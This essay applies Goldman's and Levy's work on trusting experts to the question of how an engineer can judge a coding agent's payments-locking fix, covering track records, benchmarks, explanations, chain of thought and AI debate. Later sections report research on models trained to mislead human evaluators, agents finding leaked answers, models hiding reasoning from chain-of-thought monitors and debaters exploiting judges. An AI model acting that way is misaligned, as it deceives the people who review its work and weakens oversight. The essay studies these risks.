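Levy doubts that novices can justify their trust in experts by applying criteria to them, and would give institutions much of the job of making trust well founded. He compares the problem to one in trade. As societies grew and people could move easily between cities and countries, buyers could no longer rely on knowing a seller's reputation, so governments introduced rules and traders formed trade associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants similar mechanisms for knowledge, so that the signs people already use to decide whom to trust match how reliable the sources are. For example,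 reliable news would reach more people, and widely trusted institutions would endorse well-supported claims.

Outside evaluators could do part of this work for coding agents, and a large company could do some of it internally. The company could pool the records of all its teams, pay specialists to examine a sample of each agent's locks, and decide which agents may work on payments. An engineer could then follow the company's rule without judging a lock herself. The specialists would still have to solve the original problem of evaluating the agents, but they would solve it once for several hundred engineers.

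She would need some reason to trust the rule, since a company can also approve an agent because it is cheap. The basis for the approval is easier to check than a locking scheme. She can ask who examined the locks, how many they examined and what they found.

Levy admits that none of this is easy, especially without giving too much power to governments or companies that might abuse it. Coding agents make it harder because if specialists take three months to examine an agent's locks, its supplier may have replaced the model by then. The approval also has to be specific. The engineer would learn almost nothing about simultaneous retries from a general label like "safe for business use", and the label might make her less likely to ask.

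## Whether a non-expert can read a track record

Whether an engineer or her company approves a coding agent depends partly on how the agent has performed before. Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert. But it isn't obvious how a novice could use one. To count an expert's successes, the novice has to know which of the expert's answers were right, and a novice is someone who can't tell. If she could, it would be odd to say the questions required an expert.

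Goldman's solution is that a novice can check some answers later, as with the eclipse over Santa Fe. If an astronomer repeatedly predicts eclipses correctly, novices can infer that she has some special way of knowing about them, even if they don't know what it is. Similarly, an agent that names the cause of an outage before the engineer finds it gives her much better evidence of its competence than one that explains the outage afterward.

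Repairs, such as fixing the broken air conditioner, give novices the same kind of evidence. Goldman adds in passing that the repaired system should recover faster than untreated systems do. In the payments example, double charges might have stopped because a mobile network fixed a fault and fewer connections dropped. The engineer can check this because she tried the new code on only a small share of traffic. If customers on the old code were still charged twice that week and customers on the new code weren't, the network can't be the explanation.

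She might still suspect that the agent was lucky. Goldman's point about the 10,000 medicines also applies to the first moon landing, where engineers had to pick a series of steps that would work from among countless others that wouldn't. Finding a bug is a smaller problem of the same type. If the cause could be in any of 400 functions, a guesser would name the right one once in 400 tries, and would get four such bugs in a row right about once in 26 billion tries. An agent that has found four in a row is clearly good at finding bugs.

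But much of an agent's record consists of changes after which nothing went wrong, and luck explains those far more easily. Suppose each change a mediocre agent makes to the receipts page has a 95% chance of being harmless. It then has a 36% chance of making 20 harmless changes in a row ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), so a streak of that length is only weak evidence that an agent is excellent rather than mediocre.

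### Repair and maintenance

Levy accepts that a record of repairs can help someone choose between two mechanics, but he points out that outsiders can judge repair much more easily than maintenance. If a driver's new brake pads work well, she has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but hardly any that the old ones needed replacing. She could ask how often her friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but her friends may drive on flatter roads or brake more gently. Levy says she would need a wide sample of drivers randomly assigned to mechanics to find out properly.

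The double-charging fix is partly a repair and partly maintenance. The engineer can confirm that it stopped a fault customers had noticed. It is also meant to prevent faults she has never seen, such as a second charge after a lock expires or a server crashes. If no such charges appear for six months, the fix may have prevented several of them, or the conditions for one may never have arisen.

Suppose the agent then recommends replacing the company's lock server because the old one might lose locks under heavy load. She approves, and no locks go missing in the following year, but none had gone missing in the year before either. The replacement counts as another success on the agent's record, although nobody knows whether it was necessary.

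A software company can get closer than a driver to the experiment that Levy describes. It can assign similar jobs to two agents by tossing a coin, so that neither is deliberately given the easier ones. It can also run the old and new lock servers side by side. This won't help if the old server would lose a lock only once every few years, but the engineer could ask for a demonstration on a copy of the old server under artificially heavy load. If the copy loses locks and the new server doesn't under the same load, she can check this piece of maintenance as she would a repair, by seeing that the fault is gone.

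### Three hundred clean changes

Suppose another team at the company has accepted 300 changes from the same agent, and none has visibly failed. If every change has the same chance $v$ of a visible failure, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is

$(1 - v)^{300}$

This drops below 5% once $v$ is above about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the agent's rate of visible failures is below about 1%. (For any long clean record, dividing three by the number of changes gives nearly the same limit.)

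What the team really wants to know is the rate of defects, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Call this rate $d$, and let $s$ be the share of defects that show within the period. Then $v = s \times d$, and the limit on the defect rate is

$d < \dfrac{0.01}{s}$

If only a fifth of defects show, the true defect rate could still be about 5%. The 300 changes would then contain about 15 defects. On average, three of those would have shown by now, but there would be about a 5% chance that none had.

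So the value of the record depends heavily on $s$, which varies with the type of code. People notice nearly every mistake in the wording of a web page, so for that work the limit stays close to 1%. If only one locking defect in 50 shows within a year, a record of 300 clean changes to locks would be compatible with a defect rate of 50%, making it nearly worthless. The team can't estimate $s$ from the same record. It could check how long each locking fault from the past ten years took to appear, but that list leaves out the faults that nobody has found yet, so the team would probably overestimate $s$.

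In the payments engineer's own record, two of 40 changes caused known trouble. If a fifth of defects show, those two visible failures suggest about ten defects in all and a success rate nearer 75% than 95%. She needed 98% confidence to skip the outside review of the locking scheme. For a clean record alone to put the defect rate below 2%, she would need about 750 changes to this type of code without a visible failure, which would take almost 19 years at 40 changes a year.

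She could learn much faster by having a specialist look for hidden defects. Suppose the specialist, who catches nine defects out of ten, examines 30 of the agent's old locking changes, chosen at random, and finds none. The defect rate is then probably below about 11%. If only one defect in 50 shows by itself, these 30 examined changes are much better evidence than 300 unexamined ones that have caused no trouble. At $1,000 each, the examinations would cost $30,000, which is too much for one locking scheme but may be reasonable for a company with hundreds of engineers using the same agent.

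All these limits assume that the next change resembles the earlier ones and comes from the same agent. If 290 of the 300 changes were edits to web forms and only ten involved locks, a team with no visible failures in those ten can conclude only that the rate of visible failures for locks is below about 26%. People also give agents harder jobs as they get used to them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during 2026. A team's record from January may therefore cover much easier work than the team gives the agent in July.

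### Passing tests and getting merged

Most engineers don't have 300 changes of their own to count, but they can use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a program that marks the answers. A benchmark has hundreds of tasks, and every agent attempts the same ones, so no agent can score higher by getting easier tasks. It is still hard to know how much passing a task shows about an agent's competence.

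In August 2025, METR tested whether code that passes a project's tests is also fit to merge, meaning good enough for the maintainers to add to the project. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent hadn't seen the tests that the projects' own developers had written, and its code passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 attempts by hand and found none fit to merge, including four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the central part of the task wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four. The tasks had originally taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

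Both projects have unusually high standards, and a small company might accept code with little documentation. The one attempt with the wrong central logic matters more to the payments engineer than the other three, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench screened to remove unfair tasks. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed five AI models' 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

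Even with this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Roughly half the changes that passed the tests weren't fit to merge. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. METR points out that each model had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. It expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults and thinks benchmarks are still useful for comparing models.

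The maintainers' verdicts weren't perfect evidence either, since they rejected about a third of the human changes their own projects had accepted. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. A supervisor who asks one expert whether an agent's change is good enough should expect some of this noise.

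Failing the tests was much better evidence than passing them. The maintainers also looked at failed attempts on 27 of the problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. So a non-expert can safely count a failed test against an agent, at least on a benchmark that people have checked for unfair tests, but she should give much less weight to a pass.

### Weak tests and leaked answers

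The tests themselves can be faulty. OpenAI found so many problems with SWE-bench Verified that it stopped treating the scores as useful evidence of coding ability. One problem was contamination, where a benchmark's tasks or answers end up in a model's training data. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

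*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the replacement benchmark. AI agents and an automatic filter picked out suspicious tasks, and five experienced software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

Broken tasks can push a score in either direction. Some tests required details missing from the instructions and so rejected working code. Others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes passed. Human reviewers judged weak tests to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. If about 30% of all tasks are broken, as the overall estimate implies, an agent that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of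 those passes may have been deserved, but the score doesn't show how many.

An agent can also come across an answer during the test. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent sometimes found the human developer's solution online, because the projects were public. METR noticed this by reading the attempts and excluded those runs. Someone who saw only a pass rate could not have noticed it.

These faults partly support Levy's view that it takes expertise to read a record. OpenAI employs some of the world's most experienced evaluators of coding agents, yet it recommended a benchmark it later had to disown. A payments engineer could not realistically have discovered the problem herself. She could look for a published review, since Epoch AI has begun to grade benchmarks, but there may not be a useful one. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in one recent batch of reviews, one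 benchmark was rated as verified and three were rated as flawed, while four more had published too little information for a verdict.

### Work that experts graded by hand

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary benchmarks can mislead. Benchmark designers often want to show progress over earlier models rather than compare models with people, and they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train a model for the benchmark, much as a school might coach a pupil for the SAT. Epoch tried to avoid these problems by giving models tasks from its own work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's.

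Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This percentage measures how much of a detailed marking scheme a model satisfied, not how many tasks it did acceptably, and work that satisfies two-thirds of the scheme can still be unusable. In November, Hong reported higher top averages for newer models, but no model met the standard for employees on any task.

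For a supervisor, this record has a great advantage over a pass rate. The people who set the standard also had to use the work, so she doesn't have to wonder whether a test covered the right things. But she has to trust the graders, and a panel of AI models couldn't easily replace them, since the models in Hong's test tended to rate their own output above better human work. Eleven tasks are a small sample, and none involved stopping a payments service from charging people twice. The results are good evidence that an agent with a high benchmark score can still produce unacceptable work, but weak evidence about how often an agent gets a lock wrong.

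### Records for one type of task

The agent with the best overall score may not be the best at the kind of work an engineer does. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split Epoch's index of benchmark results by subject. GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score, at 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found something similar a few weeks later in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using a separate benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they called it bad at software engineering.

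Coding agents' success rates can vary widely between types of work within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished jobs for the company's researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October the estimated rate was 79% for jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

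With a gap this large, the average success rate depends mostly on the mix of jobs. If a team gives its agents 90 monitoring jobs and ten serving jobs, they will succeed about 74% of the time. With ten monitoring jobs and 90 serving jobs, the same agents will succeed about 30% of the time. A manager who saw only the totals might conclude that the agents had got much worse.

The payments engineer's job is more like serving AI models than like monitoring, because a payments service and a model-serving system both have to handle many requests at once. She shouldn't simply adopt the agent's 25% at serving as her estimate, because serving code raises problems that a payments service doesn't have, such as how to use expensive chips efficiently. But the 25% is a good reason to disregard the agent's 79% at monitoring when she evaluates its work on locks.

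She also has to check how success is defined. According to the summary published with Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), a news report on the same figures, agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But OpenAI had estimated how often agents succeeded *without human intervention*. The other 75% can include jobs that an agent finished well after a researcher answered one question, and a supervisor who plans to stay involved wouldn't count those as failures.

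The people who assign the jobs also affect the record. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But the company warned, according to EconoTimes, that its researchers may have changed which jobs they gave the agents. The rate would have risen without any improvement in the agents if the researchers had learned to keep the hopeless jobs for themselves, and it would understate the improvement if they had begun delegating harder ones. A supervisor whose agent's record has improved can tell whether the agent itself got better only if she has kept notes on the jobs she didn't delegate.

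### New versions and old records

By the time an agent has a record long enough to judge it by, its supplier may have replaced it. By 23 October 2026, Epoch had published results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied at 65%. By 17 November it had also published results for their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 17 points apart. An engineer who had concluded from the older results that it didn't matter which company she chose would have been out of date within weeks. At 40 changes a year, she would have added only a few to her own record in that time.

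An older version's record is some evidence about a newer one, since a company that has built several good agents will probably build another. But a version that is better on average can have new weaknesses. In its 2026 study, METR sorted each model's rejected changes by their main fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests but didn't do the job. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more success with the maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its failures were just matters of code quality. A supervisor who had learned to look for poor style in one model's work might therefore have missed broken logic in another's.

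A new model may not be better at every type of job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 is faster and considerably cheaper than Claude Fable 5.1. He judges it not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. If that is right, old track records may still be a fair guide for easy jobs but go out of date quickly for hard ones.

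A team that keeps its old jobs can recover some of what it loses. It might save 50 of them, including several that earlier versions got wrong, along with tests that catch the known mistakes. Running a new version on all 50 takes an afternoon and gives the team a record for that version before any customer depends on the result, which would be impossible with a newly hired mechanic. The team has to keep the saved jobs private, or their answers may leak into training. The jobs also reveal only faults that the team already knows how to detect, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a new version is free of defects that no earlier version had.

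If the supplier lets customers choose a version, the engineer could keep the old one, which has a known record, for payments and try the new one on web forms. She would give up whatever the new version does better, and the supplier will eventually withdraw the old one.

### What users notice

Many supervisors don't count anything and rely on their impression of how an agent has been doing. METR's trial of developer speed gives a strong reason not to do this. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to do real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

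The result also surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models could already solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR later suggested that some of the slowdown may be explained by the fact that code can pass tests without being fit to merge. If an agent's code works but needs another half-hour of tidying, a developer may remember how quickly the agent wrote it and forget the time spent tidying it.

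These developers were experts on their own projects, and timing their work could have settled the question they got wrong. An engineer's impression of how many hidden defects an agent leaves in its locks is likely to be much less accurate, because a faulty lock may not cause a noticeable problem for a year, whereas she can see immediately whether a page looks right.

In early 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. It found that AI was probably now making developers faster, but it couldn't say by how much. Some developers wouldn't take part if they had to do some of their work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The trial therefore probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. The developers' enthusiasm may have been justified by then, but that had become hard to measure.

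The same thing can happen in a company. Once everyone uses an agent for everything, nobody knows how long the work would have taken without it, or how many defects people would have introduced. To find out, a team could choose a few suitable jobs each month and flip a coin for each to decide whether a person or the agent does it.

The payments engineer would do much better with a simple log than with her memory. When she accepts a change, she could record the agent's version, the type of job and what she expects to happen, and later add the time she spent on corrections and the date of any fault. She should keep the entry open after the change goes live, because a locking change that has run for a week has been tested far less than one that has run through a year of slow bank replies, even if both look clean in the log.

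## Whether good explanations show competence

A log of an agent's changes takes months to become useful, but the agent's explanation comes with the code. The payments agent can explain why no retry gets past its lock, and it answers follow-up questions within seconds. If a colleague did this, most engineers would conclude that the colleague understood locks.

### Following an argument and watching one

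Goldman distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify a listener's belief. In direct argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to believe the premises and to think they strongly support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, she can't assess the argument itself, so she judges the expert's ability from how the expert argues.

An agent's explanation can sometimes justify the engineer in accepting a design, regardless of her opinion of the agent. Suppose the agent prevents double charges by relying on the payment processor's reference numbers instead of locks. She can check in a log that every retry carries the same number, and in the processor's documentation that the processor refuses duplicates. She can easily see why these two premises rule out a double charge. The argument for the locking scheme might have 40 steps about expiry times and server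 failures, and she would have to take most of them on trust. She therefore has a reason to prefer designs with short, checkable explanations, even if they run a little slower.

For a listener who can't follow the argument, Goldman's main indicator of expertise is dialectical superiority, which means that one expert answers an opponent's points and the opponent fails to respond in kind. He treats it as a real but inconclusive sign that the expert has more information or better methods.

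Goldman has much less confidence in quickness and smoothness, because coaching can produce both. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued in 1998 that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it. Brewer's examples are the sophists of ancient Greece and courts in which each side hires its own experts.

Levy thinks dialectical superiority is little better. It can expose people who barely know the subject or who argue badly, but it can't distinguish a real expert from a well-briefed industry spokesman. He cites Guerrero, who made the point about coached speakers. Levy expects prepared debaters to outshine experts "every single time" unless the experts are good debaters too. His claim seems too strong, since an expert can sometimes steer the argument to something the audience can check, as Anderson's palaeontologist did by naming six fossil animals. But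 it is a fair warning about disputes that stay technical.

An engineer who questions a single agent can't even use dialectical superiority, because the agent has no opponent whose points might go unanswered. She can judge the agent only by how quickly and smoothly it answers, and these are the signs Goldman trusts least.

### What fluency shows when a system is fluent about everything

A convincing explanation is evidence that a piece of work is sound only if people or systems seldom explain faulty work as convincingly. In terms of odds:

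$\dfrac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{convincing})}{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{convincing})} = \dfrac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \dfrac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{faulty})}$

Suppose the engineer is 95% confident in the locking scheme before she reads any explanation, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that human contractors give convincing explanations of 90% of their sound locking schemes and 30% of their faulty ones, because people are often vague about problems they haven't thought through. A convincing explanation from a contractor would triple her odds to 57 to 1, making her about 98.3% confident, just enough to skip the outside review.

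Now suppose the agent convincingly explains 98% of its sound locks and 90% of its faulty ones. A convincing explanation would raise her confidence that a lock is sound only from 95% to about 95.4%. She learns much less from the agent's explanations than from the contractor's because the agent is better at explaining things.

These rates are invented, but there is evidence that training can raise the second. Developers often train language models on human approval, which creates something like Brewer's market for demeanour. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after such training, with three to ten minutes per answer. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about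 a long text and by 18.3 points on programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators had thought of, and the programs also became harder to read.

Nobody had set out to make the model misleading. The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time, so the figures don't apply to a 2026 agent. But engineers can face similar time pressure, for example when they have 30 changes to approve before lunch.

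Readers may also trust a system too easily just because it gives an explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which an apparent explanation made people trust an AI system even though the explanation's content was random and unrelated to the output. It also reports that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written search summaries click through to check it against the source.

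### Explanations and change summaries

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (July 2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues tested whether explanations help programmers notice wrong code. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true, such as that a list is in order. They showed 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions. Each function came with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the programmers had to decide whether it described the function correctly. Most of the assertions also had an explanation in plain English.

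The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident about both. For one function, which finds the items two lists share, 92% of the programmers recognised the correct assertion and 10% recognised the incorrect one. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that more experienced programmers did better.

The explanations didn't improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Programmers who read explanations that left out part of what the assertion required were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had no explanation, although Kaufman and colleagues describe that difference as anecdotal. Those who read the incomplete explanations were also more confident, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

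A programmer in the study approved 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by about 1.45. If the payments engineer judged locking schemes this well, approving one would raise her confidence in it from 95% to about 96.5%. She would probably do worse, since a locking scheme is much harder to judge than one line about a short function.

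A more basic problem with explanations of whole changes is that people may not read them. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants largely ignored GitHub Copilot's summaries of its own edits and its instructions for finding bugs. More than half complained about how much code Copilot returned after each request, though a short summary ought to be most useful when there is a lot of code to read.

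More detailed explanations don't always lead to more agreement. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) gave software engineers AI code reviews with full, moderate or no explanations. Those who saw full explanations reported the most trust, but they rejected the AI's recommendation more often than those who saw moderate explanations. The extra detail may have given them more to disagree with. The experiment didn't vary whether the recommendations were right, so the rejections could have been good judgment or needless suspicion.

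People who can't program have to rely even more on explanations. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) asked business users to judge plain-language explanations of data analysis code. The researchers warned participants to distrust the AI and rewarded them for doing so, so any mistakes they missed can't be explained by their not looking. The results suggested that formats other than ordinary prose may support more reliable judgments. The paper also cites earlier studies in which people with limited programming skill used explanations to understand and repair AI-written code, especially when the explanations clarified jargon and showed what the program did as it ran.

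For the locking scheme, an explanation of that type could be a timeline:

| Second | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the lock and asks the bank to charge the card | Waits |
| 30 | Its lock expires | Takes the lock, finds no recorded charge and asks the bank to charge the card |
| 31 | The bank confirms the charge | Still waiting for the bank |
| 61 | Finished | The bank confirms a second charge |

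The engineer can see the fault in this timeline without knowing how locks work, but she couldn't see it if the agent only told her that "the lock guarantees exclusive access for the duration of the operation." So she should ask for timelines. If a timeline reveals a fault, she has direct justification for believing the fault exists, but the agent can only draw timelines for sequences of events it has considered.

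### Reasoning that the supervisor can read

Many models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Writing it gives a model extra room for computation and tends to make its answers more accurate. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* points out that several studies have found the text doesn't always reflect the process that led to the answer. So although the model writes it while working on the problem, it may not be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards for an audience.

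That paper, from November 2026, argues that visible reasoning encourages people to defer to AI for the wrong reasons. A chain of thought may state an assumption, reconsider it and revise it, as a person does when thinking aloud. This makes the model look capable of judging in a person's place. The resemblance isn't enough to produce deference, since most people can think, but we wouldn't let most of them calculate a dose of medicine. The user must also believe that the model knows better than she does, as an engineer already does if she gave the agent the job because it is better at locks.

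The paper's argument is conceptual, with no experiment measuring the size of the effect, and it doesn't claim that visible reasoning always increases deference. The paper concludes that people should stop asking models to give reasons for their outputs. This goes too far for software, because a reason may contain something the engineer can check. If the chain of thought mentions that the lock expires after thirty seconds, she has learned something important, even if that sentence played no part in producing the code.

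A model's written reasoning may also reveal what it is doing, so that a person or another AI system can catch it doing something wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models' reasoning was generally understandable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. By November, OpenAI's researchers were more worried. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied two abilities that could make the reasoning less revealing: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

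The first ability improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text, and some changes to their design also improved it. The second could increase when developers trained models by trial and error or on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, and they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

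The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

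These tests mostly concern models that might hide something, while the payments engineer is more likely to face an honest oversight. But the 40-minute result matters to her too, because a model that can solve such a problem without writing anything down can also make a decision about a lock that way. If the visible reasoning never mentions server crashes, she can't tell whether the agent ruled them out or never considered them.

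An agent's chain of thought is more informative when it mentions a problem than when it doesn't. If the agent writes that it couldn't make a test pass and will skip it, the user has an excellent reason to stop and look. A page of confident steps is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

She may not see the original reasoning anyway, and a summary may leave out the one line about the skipped test. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI showed its customers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but the default depended on the model, and some models showed nothing by default.

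### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate gives the agent an opponent, which it otherwise lacks. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. The judge would pick the winner, and the systems would learn from those decisions during training.

The honest debater might win because it is usually harder to tell a lie that survives questioning than to expose one. A debater with a false conclusion must have a false step in its argument, and the opponent can ask the judge to check only that step. If the agent says that no request can lose its lock early, an opponent could reply that the lock expires after thirty seconds. The agent might then say that the bank always answers sooner. The dispute is now about how fast the bank answers, which the engineer knows.

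This argument has a mathematical version. A judge with limited time who reads a single proof can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. With two ideal debaters, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is much larger. But real debaters aren't ideal, and a dishonest one may build an argument so long and tangled that its honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the false step. Researchers have designed versions of debate to reduce this risk, mostly in theory so far.

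In the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. Without help, human judges were right 60% of the time and weaker AI judges 48%. Debate raised these figures to 88% and 76%. Later that year, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gain in the first study had evidently come from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

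The engineer falls between these two cases. She can open every file, but she is very unlikely to notice one line about an expiry time in 2,000 lines of code unless somebody points to it.

The most relevant newer experiment is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One AI model wrote a solution, a second said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The experiment compared this setup with consultancy, in which the first model defends its answer and no second model responds.

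Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models, but in only one of the three that worked on code. In that one, it raised the judge's score by 14 points, or by 7.3 points with simpler instructions, on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. It made no measurable difference in the other two code combinations. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. One-sided defences had made them more likely to agree with the first model, whether it was right or wrong.

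Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when both the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the unsuccessful combinations, judges checked less once a critic had spoken and tended just to summarise the disagreement. The pattern is promising, but it rests on only five combinations. It fits Goldman's distinction well, since a judge who checks the objection gets direct justification, while one who weighs up the two speakers relies on their performance.

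A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of reply changed almost no verdicts. This counts against relying on dialectical superiority, at least with AI judges, because dialectical superiority depends on who can answer whom. A second model arguing for the same answer also didn't produce the benefit in the code tasks where Elasky and colleagues tried it.

Debate may help people more than it helps weaker AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI consultant didn't improve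 accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges, and some did worse after it.

This is encouraging, but the judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after hearing both sides. None of the topics was code, and the judges couldn't run anything to see who was right. Combining several people's votes, and weighting some more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

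Debate may also reduce the problem that Wen and colleagues found, since an opponent can expose an answer that is convincing but wrong. Carro and colleagues mention two attempts from 2026 to train models through debate. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less gaming of the grader than standard training with AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

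### Cross-examining the agent about the payments fix

If the engineer questions the agent about its locking scheme, she is running a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says of anyone who has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. The paper adds that in earlier experiments with people, the consultant caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. Those consultants were told to defend a wrong answer half the time, which a coding agent isn't, so the results probably exaggerate the danger. Even so, asking questions may not protect her much. When Elasky and colleagues let an AI judge ask questions in preliminary tests, its accuracy didn't change significantly.

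The engineer has an advantage over those judges because she can test some of the answers. She might ask what happens if the bank takes thirty-one seconds to respond. If the agent replies that the service renews the lock every ten seconds until the bank responds, she can simulate a bank that takes thirty-one seconds and count the charges. If it replies that the bank never takes that long, she knows that it is wrong. In both cases she has her own reason to accept or reject the answer, regardless of the agent's tone.

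She can also check how far to trust the agent's explanations by asking it to defend code she knows is faulty, such as the old payments code, which charged customers twice. She could give that code to a fresh session of the agent, without mentioning the bug, and ask why it is safe. If the agent argues convincingly that it is, she should give its argument for the new code almost no weight. This is like running new tests on the old code to see whether they can fail.

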